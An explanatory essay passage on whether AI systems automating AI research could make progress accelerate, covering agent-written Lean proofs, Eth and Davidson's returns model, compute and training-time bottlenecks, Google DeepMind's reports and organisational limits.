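Work of this kind is easy to divide among agents because each theorem's statement specifies exactly what must be proved. One agent can use a theorem while another is still proving it. Lean checks the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it or read its reasoning. A failed attempt wastes some computing power but doesn't damage the rest of the project, and Lean rejects an invalid proof even if every copy makes the same mistake.

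Both teams also knew from the start that a proof existed and roughly how it went. In most research, people don't know which approach will work, or whether any will. No program can check a new training method the way Lean checks a proof, so researchers have to test it by experiment.

Some parts of AI research are easier to check than others. For example, an agent can test within minutes whether a rewritten program runs faster and gives the same output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will help most with such tasks, which could produce a spurt of progress that ends when the other tasks become the bottleneck. Suppose two necessary processes each take 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles.

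Neither project measured how the number of agents affected its speed. Dozens of agents did in days what people had expected to take years, but a thousand agents might not have finished much sooner.

### More copies, better algorithms, more copies

Unlike other workers, AI researchers can increase their own numbers by finding more efficient algorithms, which let the same chips run more copies. Those copies can then find further improvements. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

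Eth and Davidson show this with a simple model in which hardware stays fixed. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, if they triple each time | Months | Papers needed, if they rise by half each time | Months |
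|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

In the first case, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. In the second, each takes three quarters as long as the last, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Physical limits would end the process long before that, but efficiency could rise a lot first.

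Forethought's condition for acceleration depends on r, the number of times software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. In the research formula, λ/β corresponds to r. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures for the whole economy, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, give a ratio of only 0.31, so acceleration requires AI software to be much easier to improve than technology in general.

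There is some evidence that it is. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 to account for new abilities and gains made after training, which efficiency alone leaves out. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, while the model assumes no such growth. They give a 30% to 60% chance that progress would accelerate with fixed hardware if people did nothing to stop it.

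Progress that slows in this sense could still be very fast at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tests whether the loop in which AI speeds up AI research is already strong enough to sustain itself. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, which gives a return of about 1. With that return, the loop sustains itself only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which are weak evidence, suggest the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop therefore has roughly 60% of the strength it needs, though it seems to be getting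 stronger.

### Experiments need chips too

The main objection to rapid acceleration is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In the interviews with AI researchers, compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 conversations and data in five. If the number of copies grows while the number of experiments stays the same, more and more copies will be waiting to run one.

Copies also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If a laboratory keeps moving chips from experiments to AI researchers, those researchers will eventually have too few experiments to learn from.

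Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could find mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. But if the best models become far more capable, researchers may learn less about them from small experiments, and useful tests will need more compute.

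The importance of experiments depends on how well thinking can replace them, which nobody knows. If progress depends equally on the number of researchers and the number of experiments, each raised to the power 0.5, 100 times as many researchers with the same number of experiments would make progress 10 times as fast. If every idea needs its own experiment, adding researchers makes no difference. One attempt to estimate how well thinking can replace experiments, using laboratories' past spending, was inconclusive.

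Training new models takes time too. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. But if runs can't get shorter than some minimum, progress can't keep accelerating. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), such a minimum is particularly likely. Growth would then speed up as AI took over the research, before settling at a high but constant rate. For example, if every cycle took a week and improved AI by 10%, AI would improve about 140-fold in a year.

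In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and investment in the organisation. In November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

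AI can contribute a great deal while progress stays steady if research gets harder as fast as AI makes researchers more productive. Models can also come out more often while each one improves by less. The October report is better evidence about acceleration because it refers to a measured trend, but that trend can't rule out a speed-up that began shortly before October.

### Organisations change more slowly

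Even if AI research accelerates, the rest of the economy may not keep up. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the speed of that transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits AI's successes in mathematics.

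Businesses have been slow to change so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. A company that can hire 10,000 virtual workers still has to decide what they should do, give them access to its records, check their work and take responsibility for it. If managers can review only 100 projects a month, more copies will mostly add to the number of projects waiting for review.

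Copies could do some of the reviewing, and new companies could organise around AI from the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that human decisions and institutional schedules will speed up less than technology, but they see this mainly as a danger, since governments would have less time to respond to each new development.

Organisational limits are weakest inside AI laboratories. A laboratory can put new copies to work on its own research without waiting for customers or regulators, and its managers already understand the technology. AI could therefore become much better at improving algorithms before most other work changes, with little sign of it beforehand in productivity statistics.
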